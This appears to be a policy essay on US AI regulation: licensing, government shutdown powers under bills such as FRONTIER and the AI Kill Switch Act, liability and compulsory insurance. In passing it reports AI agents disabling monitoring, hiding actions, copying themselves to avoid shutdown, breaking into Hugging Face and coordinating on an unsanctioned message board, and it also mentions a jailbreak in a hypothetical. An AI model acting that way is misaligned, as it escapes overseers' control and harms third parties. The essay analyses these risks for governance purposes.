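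The politics of AI regulation are already bitter. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models that the Trump administration had considered. According to Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

Licensing would do little about Chinese models that people can already download. It could forbid American companies to host or sell them, but an attacker doesn't need an American host. Regulators could judge an open model by what it adds to those already available. If an equally capable Chinese model is free online, refusing to license an American one prevents little misuse. That reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control, because each new copy of a badly behaved agent is another chance for something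 to go wrong, however many copies already exist.

### Capacity and delay

An agency can't apply criteria that nobody knows how to measure. In its comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that there are not yet metrics for loss of control and recursive self-improvement, or a supply of certified assessors. Its particular concern was that Congress could override state laws on the first day and then take years to build the system meant to replace them. The December bills avoid the worst of this because they leave stronger state laws in place.

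A weak agency is more dangerous under a licensing system than under a reporting one, because its approval would reassure people. The agency could start with what it can already check, such as the security of the weights and the limits on agents' permissions, and add tests of how models tend to behave as those tests improve. It could also issue short licences, so that one granted by mistake early on would expire within a year.

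Delaying a model's release can harm safety as well as business. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months on public benchmarks, so a 90-day review would leave hospitals and software companies about a month to defend themselves with a new model before attackers had a similar open one. Giving defenders early access would solve most of this problem, provided the agency first checked that the model was safe to connect to their networks.

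### Political abuse and free speech

A government that can refuse a licence can also hint at what would win one. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of "ideological neutrality". That order affects only what one customer buys, but the same standard would affect everyone if it became an unwritten condition of release. A developer with billions of dollars tied up in a model awaiting a licence might change the model's answers rather than argue.

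Narrow criteria, written reasons, deadlines and appeals to a court would all reduce the danger. The administration's informal approvals offer few of these protections, so a licensing statute could be an improvement in this respect. But narrow criteria also made Anthropic's draft weak on loss of control. Legislators could ease this conflict by covering any serious failure of control while requiring officials to cite recorded behaviour or a failed test, and never a model's opinions.

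Developers would probably also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case there. If releasing a model counts as speech, that rule would conflict with the main feature of a licence, that the developer has the burden of proof.

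Courts haven't settled whether model weights are speech. Weights are long lists of numbers that no one reads, and people value them mainly for what a computer does with them. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study would have a better free-speech claim than a company that sells an agent to process invoices. A company would have the weakest claim against a rule requiring a licence for internal use, because running an agent on its own servers publishes nothing.

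## Can a government order a dangerous model shut down?

Refusing a licence can keep a model out of use, but it doesn't stop one that is already running. A government can order a running model shut down only if it has the legal power to do so, and the order works only if the developer is able to switch the model off.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government's legal power to issue the order was doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented, because the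 department had applied technology-transfer rules to people who merely used a model.

### What it takes to switch a model off

A popular closed model runs as thousands of copies in many data centres. The developer can stop the copies on its own servers and cancel its customers' access within minutes. But cloud companies that resell the model may run it on their own machines, and a government agency may keep a copy on an isolated network. The developer therefore needs contracts and technical controls that make them stop too.

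Agents are harder to stop. Switching off the model prevents an agent from making further decisions, but does not stop the programs it has already started. If the agent in the hospital example had launched a training run, rented a server and created a new password, engineers would have to find and disable all three.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Its final text defined this as stopping a covered model's training and shutting down the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. Legislators added that limit after supporters of open models objected that nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down what their customers were running, which could have stopped some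 copies that a developer couldn't reach.

A developer's shutdown switch has no effect on released or stolen weights, whether the danger is misuse or loss of control. If a thief copies the weights, or a model copies itself to a stranger's machine, someone has to find the machine running the copy and turn it off. According to a supporter quoted by Congressman Ted Lieu, some models in controlled tests have tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere to avoid shutdown. The switch should therefore work without the model's cooperation.

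### The Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would legally require companies to have this ability. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write rules requiring them to be able to stop a model from running, suspend particular accounts, end all access, and shut the model down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. A sudden shutdown could itself hurt people, for example if a hospital depends on the model.

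The bill's emergency power is narrower than its sponsors' announcement suggests. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million
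- the model hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Three of the four don't require an injury, so the Secretary could respond to a customer-service agent that hid its actions, even if it had done no damage. Misuse is covered less well. If a terrorist used the model to kill 10 people, the Secretary could argue that the developer hadn't intended that use, but only after the deaths.

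All four kinds exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said its model broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the bill might not have covered the best-known incident its sponsors cited. The Secretary could argue that a test stops being structured once the model escapes, but the bill doesn't define "structured testing". The printed text is dated 13 July, and the drafters may have finished it before they knew how the break-in happened.

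The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. On a literal reading, this excludes an unreleased agent, which earns no revenue. CISA could change the definition by rule, and would have to for the bill to protect the hospitals from the second attack.

### FRONTIER's section 8, step by step

Section 8 of the July U.S. House text of FRONTIER gives the Secretary of Commerce the emergency power. Regardless of a frontier developer's revenue, the power covers its development, deployment and internal use of a frontier model, so the Secretary could halt a training run or restrict an unreleased agent.

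| Stage | What the Secretary needs | How long it lasts | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | None at this stage, except on constitutional claims |
| Final order | A written finding with facts and reasons | 90 days | In the federal district court in Washington, D.C. |
| Renewal | A new written finding on the current facts | Up to 90 days each time | The same court |

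Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix the problem promptly after issuing the order.

The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges it.

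The order can be narrow. It could forbid one use, exclude one group of customers, or let an agent run only while disconnected from the internet. It must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it when the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and its successors. It also binds anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them, which should include a cloud company that resells the model.

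Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The developer couldn't avoid a suspension by fine-tuning and renaming the model, or by using it to train a smaller one. But a competitor that had trained its own model on the suspended model's public answers wouldn't be bound, because it isn't acting together with the developer.

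A late hearing could cause a provisional order to lapse before the Secretary issues a final one. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, and on 11 March the developer asks for a hearing. The decision is due by 10 April and the order lapses on 15 April, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the hearing runs a week late, the provisional order lapses first. The Secretary can't issue a final order without a provisional one in force, and can't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts, so the model could go back into use. Congress could prevent this by extending the provisional order until the Secretary decides, up to a fixed limit.

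### A misuse case

Suppose someone posts a trick online that gets past a public model's safeguards. Beginners can use it to get a program that would shut down the computers of 300 hospitals at once. Government testers confirm that the trick works.

Section 8 suits this case well. The model is helping people make a cyber weapon, and officials can show that one attack might seriously injure more than 50 people. The Secretary could give the developer 12 hours to block the trick. If that failed, the Secretary could restrict hacking help to vetted customers while everyone else kept using the model for other tasks. People who already had the program would keep it, but new attackers would still need the developer's servers, so even a late order would help somewhat.

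The developer might argue that a free Chinese model gives the same help. FRONTIER partly addresses this, since its exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". But the weapons clause separately requires help that is "not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that help from a free model is publicly available. Congress should make the two provisions match.

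If the dangerous model had open weights, an order could only stop the developer from distributing or hosting it.

### A loss-of-control case

If the unreleased agent that broke into the hospital group were above FRONTIER's compute threshold, the order's usefulness would depend on when the Secretary acted.

| What has happened | Could the Secretary show imminent catastrophic risk? | Would an order to the developer work? |
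|---|---|---|
| The agent has twice disabled its monitoring but done no damage | Doubtful | Yes |
| The agent has found a way into the hospitals' network | Probably | Yes |
| Copies are running on the hospitals' machines | Yes | Only against the original |

A shutdown order becomes easier to justify legally as the danger grows, but it also becomes less useful. Just after the agent disables its monitoring, a single instruction to cut its network access would be enough to contain it, but the Secretary would have to argue that disabling the monitoring created a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties in a single incident. Once the copies are in the hospitals, nobody would dispute the danger, but the order would bind the developer, which doesn't control the hospitals' machines. Section 8 also doesn't clearly let the Secretary make the developer help victims find and remove the copies.

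The middle stage might last only minutes. FRONTIER gives developers 24 hours to report the most urgent incidents, so the Secretary would probably hear about it too late.

FRONTIER has a weaker tool for the early stage. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could make a very large developer obtain a new independent assessment, which might recommend better monitoring. That would help if the agent's behaviour got worse over several months, but the assessment wouldn't suspend anything while it was under way.

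### Does the danger have to be "imminent"?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present, so it would cover an agent that has disabled its monitoring even if the resulting disaster were a year away. On this reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing to the ordinary definition of catastrophic risk.

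A developer would argue that Congress must have meant something by the word, and that it normally refers to harm about to happen. Courts sometimes consider the ordinary meaning of a term that a statute has defined, as the Supreme Court did with "chemical weapon" in *Bond v. United States* (2014). If the developer won, section 8 would still work for many cases of misuse, because officials can point to a particular plot or to a trick that anyone can repeat, but it would not work for a model that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious harm.

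It is reasonable to require some urgency, because Section 8 lets the government stop a lawful business before any court has heard the case, and slower dangers leave time for ordinary rules and hearings. But loss of control may go from easy to correct to impossible to correct without any obvious emergency in between.

Federal workplace safety law has a better definition of imminent danger, which covers any danger that could cause death or serious harm immediately or before the ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. An AI law could similarly allow an emergency order when a loss of control might become irreversible before ordinary enforcement could work. The Secretary would have to show how quickly the developer might lose the ability to correct the model, instead of predicting the date of a disaster.

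### Anthropic's draft and its critics

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government halt a model only if the risk was imminent and a court approved. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that a judge in Washington would make the decision.

| | FRONTIER, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
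|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the shutdown | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Must an incident have happened? | No | Yes | No |
| When a court first hears the case | After a final order, up to 45 days later | After the order, if the company petitions | Before the order |

The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, according to Hashim. It would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would be unlikely to ignore that harm, since the department has to prove the risk to win, but listing only the harms of an order suggests that judges should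 hesitate to grant one.

The evaluators were another weak point. According to Bot Mutiny, they would certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department would depend on them for most of its information about internal agents. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

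Hashim gives the draft credit for good rules on company security and for dealing with failures of containment and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, much as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said that the draft didn't replace the government's export controls or other national security powers, and that a revision would make clearer that states could regulate a lab's capacity to shut down a model.

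In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this reply and rejected the comparison because ordinary workplace accidents don't threaten a permanent loss of control over the future. He added that workplace safety officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer, and said the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later.

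The workplace law offers something useful to each side. Officials must persuade a judge first, as Anthropic wants, but a temporary order issued without notice lasts at most five days, so the judge isn't committing to much. The Anthropic draft asked for a detailed case at the start, but a court could more easily grant a short order on limited evidence, then require a stronger case before extending it.

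SAFE AI's evaluators inside the companies might be the first officials to see an agent misbehave, which would partly solve the problem of late warning. The draft's power to block applies to release, so the draft should also let evaluators ask for an immediate restriction on internal use.

### Would section 8 take away existing powers?

Without a new law, the government relies on statutes written for other purposes. The June order responded to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which is a misuse concern. Export law made some sense there because it governs foreigners' access to American technology. The order also had some effect inside Anthropic because it covered the company's foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*. But an agent that runs on American servers and is overseen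 only by American staff might not involve an export.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a similar limit. It lets the President restrict transactions after declaring an emergency, but only if the threat comes at least substantially from abroad. A model that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco doesn't obviously qualify. Existing powers therefore cover foreign misuse much better than loss of control at home, where a clear emergency power would add the most.

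FRONTIER would make section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction based substantially on that risk, and no other statute would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8.

If an official said that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, only section 8 would be available. Export law might still apply if the official instead called the danger serious but not yet imminent, or described it as a matter of foreign access, so officials would have a reason to understate the danger. If the 45 days ran out before the Secretary finished the hearing, the government couldn't use another emergency power against the same risk.

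The exclusivity clause would still make the government more predictable, and the June episode suggests that predictability has some value. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the order came 10 days after President Trump told agencies to build a voluntary review system. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that, given the administration's stated policy, Anthropic should have felt free to release Fable without explicit approval.

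Congress could keep most of this benefit by barring the use of other powers only while section 8 is available. The government could use a backup power if an order lapsed for procedural reasons or if the model escaped beyond its developer's reach, provided that a court reviewed that use within days.

### Political abuse

Anthropic has reason to fear a power like this. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* reports that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk before the June order, and that Anthropic sued, arguing in part that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. In June, Just Security wrote that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and the Cato Institute complained that the officials making such decisions faced few effective constraints.

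Section 8 would improve on that by requiring the Secretary to give reasons, send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders. The department, not the developer, would have the burden of proof at the hearing. But the Secretary could overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security, and provisional orders, which need the least evidence, wouldn't have to be published.

A company that earned $40 billion a year from one model would lose about $5 billion if an order took it off the market for 45 days. An official might be able to get a concession on an unrelated matter just by mentioning the possibility of an order. The Kill Switch Act is riskier in one respect, because its orders don't expire, although companies could go to court sooner.

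It is reasonable to let the government act before a court has ruled, because a wrongful shutdown can usually be reversed and a model's escape may not be. Federal mine inspectors can already order miners out of a dangerous mine at once, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. Leaving a shutdown order in place for 45 days without a judge's review is harder to justify. A court could review the evidence within five days, with help from an independent technical adviser, while the order stayed in force.

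Early review by a judge matters most in cases of loss of control. Outside researchers can often test a government claim that a public model writes attack programs. But if officials say an unreleased agent has tried to escape, the evidence may be in logs that only the company and the government have seen. A judge who could read those logs in private would be the only outsider able to tell whether officials had found a dangerous agent or wanted to punish its developer.

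## Do liability and compulsory insurance work the same way for both risks?

Liability law can make a developer pay for damage its model has already done, which shutting the model down doesn't do. The prospect of a large bill also gives the company a reason to prevent the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggests this may be one of the strongest incentives for prevention, because a company would want to find the danger before releasing the model.

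The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. But Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have rarely had to decide who pays when an agent causes harm on its own. Responsibility could fall on the developer that trained the model or the customer that chose what to do with it.

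### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Most claims would be for negligence, so the victim would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A common test of reasonable care is whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. According to the magazine Noema, AI developers are generally liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have worked.

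Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. A design is usually defective if a safer one was practical, so court arguments often resemble those in a negligence case. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a mother sued over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to her son's suicide. The court let the case proceed on the basis that the chatbot app could be a product.

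Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the English case that started much of this law, a mill owner had to pay when water from his reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. An escaped AI agent is somewhat like the escaped water, but American courts have not yet decided that running AI agents is unusually dangerous.

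The table applies the three rules to the two attacks on the hospital group.

| Rule | The man with the grudge | The unreleased agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possible, but he committed a crime in between | Possible, but the hospitals must prove what the developer should have done |
| Product liability | Possible, if weak safeguards are a defect | Doubtful, because the company hadn't sold the agent |
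| Strict liability | Depends on whether his crime breaks the causal link | The hospitals' best claim |

### Why the cause shouldn't matter

In theory, a company that pays for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $300 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million a year, so society would be $200 million a year better off after paying for the precaution.

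A company facing liability makes the same calculation whether a precaution stops criminals or keeps AI agents under control. Officials don't need to predict which danger will come first, because the company has reason to look for both.

But suppose the company has only $20 billion in assets. It can't lose more than that, so it treats a $100 billion disaster as a $20 billion one. The precaution saves it 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, so it won't spend $300 million on it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", since a court can order it to pay but the victims can't collect the full amount. A richer company could put itself in the same position by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with few assets.

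More generally, the company takes the precaution if

Δp × A > C

where Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of disaster, A is the money available to pay victims (up to the full harm), and C is the yearly cost. Here A has to exceed $300 million ÷ 0.005, or $60 billion.

Compulsory insurance can supply the difference. With $45 billion of cover and its own $20 billion, the company has $65 billion available. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium is 1% of $45 billion, or $450 million. The precaution halves the premium, saving the company $225 million, and saves another $100 million on its own exposure. The total saving of $325 million justifies the precaution's cost.

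This works only if the insurer checks what the company does and charges accordingly. If every developer paid the same premium, the precaution would again save just $100 million. Flat premiums would be worse for a $30 billion disaster, because the insurer would pay for all of it and the company would save nothing by being careful.

### When a criminal stands between developer and victim

After the attack, the hospitals would sue the developer because the man probably has no money. The developer would argue that the man caused the harm. Courts often reject this defence when the crime was foreseeable. For example, a hotel that leaves its locks broken may have to compensate a guest who is attacked by a burglar. A developer that knew beginners were using its model to write attack programs would be in a similar position.

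The developer could also argue that the attacker would have found the program elsewhere, perhaps from a free Chinese model. If a jury believed this, it would find that the developer's carelessness made no difference, and the hospitals would lose. This causation question is close to an uplift test, except that the jury has to apply it to one man instead of a group of volunteers.

Even if the hospitals won, they might not recover much. Many states let juries divide fault by percentage, and in some, each defendant pays only its own share. If the hospitals lost $50 million and the jury put 80% of the blame on the man and the rest on the developer, the developer would owe $10 million.

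Developers would take this into account. If a company could pay for the whole $100 billion disaster in the earlier example but expected to owe only 20% of the bill, the precaution would save it $100 million. That is the same saving as for the company with $20 billion in assets, so it would also decline to take the precaution. It would take it only if it expected to owe more than 60%. More insurance wouldn't help, because the law, rather than a lack of money, would limit what the company pays. In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) listed this first among the problems with existing law, which it said would "under-deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI".

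One solution is joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any defendant. The Future of Life Institute (2026) includes it in a July model bill on product liability. A developer that paid the full amount could then try to recover the share owed by the person who misused the AI, but would be unlikely to succeed.

The developer of a closed model can read a user's conversation and refuse to help with a crime. This makes it easier to justify holding the developer liable than a knife maker, which can't see what its customers are doing and isn't made to pay for their crimes. In 2005 Congress went further and protected gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over criminal use of their products. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor conversations or step in to refuse, so the same liability rule would be harsher on them. Since it may seem unfair to make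 a company pay for someone else's crime, a reasonable compromise would be to impose joint liability only where the developer had failed to take precautions against that kind of crime.

### When there is nobody else to blame

In the second attack, there is no criminal to share liability with the developer, which both built and operated the agent. The agent has no assets, and the instruction it was given, to speed up the company's software, was harmless. Causation may be easy to show if the logs survive, but the hospitals could still lose if they can't prove that anyone was careless.

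METR's follow-up investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hugging Face could identify the attacker and the damage, but to win a negligence case it would also have to show which precaution OpenAI should have taken and that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the need for it. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* names foreseeability and causation as the two parts of tort law that unpredictable models strain most.

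Foreseeability should become easier to prove with each incident. OpenAI might say that nobody had expected agents to organise themselves on a message board, but the next developer can't make that argument. An independent verifier's warning about poor monitoring would also be strong evidence of fault. The first victim of each new kind of misbehaviour has the weakest claim, which is a problem if the first case is also the most harmful.

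The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, doesn't fill the gap because it requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, but that nobody would be responsible for under current law, Stanciuc reported. Paul Ohm, of Georgetown's law school, is more optimistic about civil claims. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations, though he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

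Strict liability would make a large difference for loss of control. If victims could prove fault in only half of these cases, the rich company in the earlier example would save $250 million in liability by taking the $300 million precaution, so it would decline. Under strict liability it would save the full $500 million, so it would take the precaution. Strict liability does less for misuse if juries still put most of the blame on the criminal. English courts went further, developing an exception to *Rylands* for escapes that a stranger deliberately causes.

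### What the liability bills would change

The table sets out the main proposals as they stood in early December. None is law.

| Proposal | When the developer pays | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Its AI system was defective or lacked proper warnings | Misuse and accidents involving products |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, autumn 2026 | It failed to take reasonable steps against hacking by its agents | Both, for hacking only |
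| CLAIM Act, House draft, October 2026 | Its agent caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Loss of control, and misuse of agents |
| SAFE AI draft | Its model took unintended action against a third party | Loss of control |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Rarely, when a professional was using the product | Neither, because it limits liability |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act mainly with consumers in mind. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. However, the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill also counts someone as a developer if they build a system for "the person's own personal or commercial use". That could cover an agent used only inside the company that built it, which ordinary product liability might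 miss. Hospitals that such an agent broke into would still have to show that it was defective. The developer could insist on comparing it with a practical alternative design, and there may not have been one.

The U.S. Congress text also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which covers contracts that shift the cost of liability. Such contracts let a developer avoid the incentive that liability creates by making its business customers promise to pay. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void these contracts for frontier developers. It would also bar the defence that a model "acted on its own".

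Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, followed the summer's break-ins. It would amend the hacking law to cover developers who knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack and who failed to take reasonable precautions, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would be liable for recklessness. Neither test depends on whether a criminal or the agent chose the target. The bill would therefore cover both hospital attacks if the man used an agent, but it would not address a pathogen.

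*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the penalties would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy said executives could go to prison. A prison sentence has an advantage over damages because executives fear it even if their company couldn't pay, and they can't insure against it. But prosecutors would have to prove the failure beyond reasonable doubt, which would be hardest for a new kind of misbehaviour.

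Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are the right people to protect against loss of control. The hospitals, for example, had no contract with the developer of the agent that attacked them, so they could not negotiate safeguards or a lower price. The draft removes the main obstacle in such cases, which is the need to prove carelessness. But it covers harm by agents, so it might not apply to a man who asks a chatbot for a program and runs it himself.

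SAFE AI's liability rule covers "unintended" actions. If that means actions that neither the developer nor the user wanted, the rule is even narrower, because it excludes cases where an agent does what a criminal intends. The rule would cover most misuse if "unintended" means anything the developer didn't intend. The sponsors should specify which meaning they intend.

Other proposals rely on a duty of care. The Senate negotiators' plan would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A foreseeability test suits misuse better than loss of control, since it is easy to foresee that criminals will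 try to use a capable model.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act goes in the opposite direction. The U.S. Senate text would give developers immunity for errors when a "learned professional" uses their product to serve a client, unless the developer was reckless or acted wilfully. Such professionals include doctors, lawyers and engineers, according to PYMNTS. To qualify, developers would first have to publish information about the model's limits. The immunity makes some sense for a doctor who can check a chatbot's diagnosis. It makes less sense for an engineer whose agent goes out of control while working on a client's power station, because the engineer couldn't have checked for a tendency that the developer itself had missed. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, though wary of expansive liability, raises a similar question about small businesses with no technical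 expertise.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has used compulsory insurance for a potentially catastrophic technology since 1957. Power companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because they couldn't buy enough cover for an accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which now pays victims in two layers:

1. Each plant's operator buys about $500 million of private insurance.
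2. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes, up to about $166 million for each reactor.

Together they provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

The cover applies to accidents caused by theft or sabotage as well as by mechanical failure or operator error, but not to acts of war. An injured neighbour doesn't need to find out whether a terrorist or a faulty valve released the radiation. An AI law could copy this feature. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a version for frontier developers, who would bear strict, limited and exclusive liability backed by compulsory insurance.

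The insurance seems to have encouraged safety too. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers work hard to price the risk of each reactor site and appear to have succeeded. They operate as a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers. The second layer also encourages safety, because each operator would pay for a rival's accident and therefore wants its rivals to run safe plants.

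A pool also avoids the winner's curse. Suppose three insurers put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.2%, 1% and 3%. The first offers the lowest premium and gets the business, even if the true chance is 1%. This problem would be worse for loss of control than for misuse, because experts disagree more about the risk of loss of control.

But the nuclear limit would be too low for AI. With a $16 billion cap, the $300 million precaution would save the developer at most $80 million, which is less than the $100 million it would save with no special law. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes smaller amounts under the Paris Convention, a European treaty on nuclear liability: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other member states. A cap for AI would have to be several times the nuclear one to change a developer's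 decision in this example.

Reactors are also easier to insure than AI agents. They stay in one place, there are fewer than 100 in the United States, and engineers have decades of data on how their parts fail. An AI developer may retrain its agent every week, and a single flaw could affect every copy at once. Even for reactors, the insurance system has never faced a disaster near the liability cap, since the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million.

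### What AI insurers cover now

Ordinary business insurance may already cover some AI accidents because older policies didn't mention AI. Insurers have begun to remove this coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In late 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for almost any claim involving AI.

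These exclusions treat misuse and loss of control alike, but others don't. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously disrupt a country. This exclusion could apply if a foreign intelligence service used a model to shut down hospitals nationwide, but it probably wouldn't if an AI agent did the same thing on its own. Insurers could spend months arguing over who had directed the attack. A compulsory policy should cover both cases, just as the nuclear policies cover sabotage.

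New insurance products tend to cover modest losses from poor performance. Munich Re insures companies against an AI system failing to meet an agreed standard, and Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's insurers, covers mistakes by chatbots and other AI tools. Such policies would pay if a customer-service bot promised the wrong refund. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for newer AI risks, which would pay for at most 0.3% of a $100 billion disaster.

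A law that required $45 billion of coverage immediately would amount to a ban, because no insurer would sell it. Congress could start with a smaller amount and raise it as the market grew, or have the large developers insure one another, as nuclear reactor operators do. Congress would also have to define the insured event. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and a definition that required the involvement of either a criminal or an escaped model would lead to such disputes.

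### When nobody is left to sue

Some disasters would cause more damage than any pool of money could cover. In the worst case, human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit or hear one, so a company that thinks only about lawsuits has no reason to prevent it, whatever the liability rule. This is true of both an engineered pandemic and a runaway AI system, though many people who worry about extinction think loss of control is the more likely cause.

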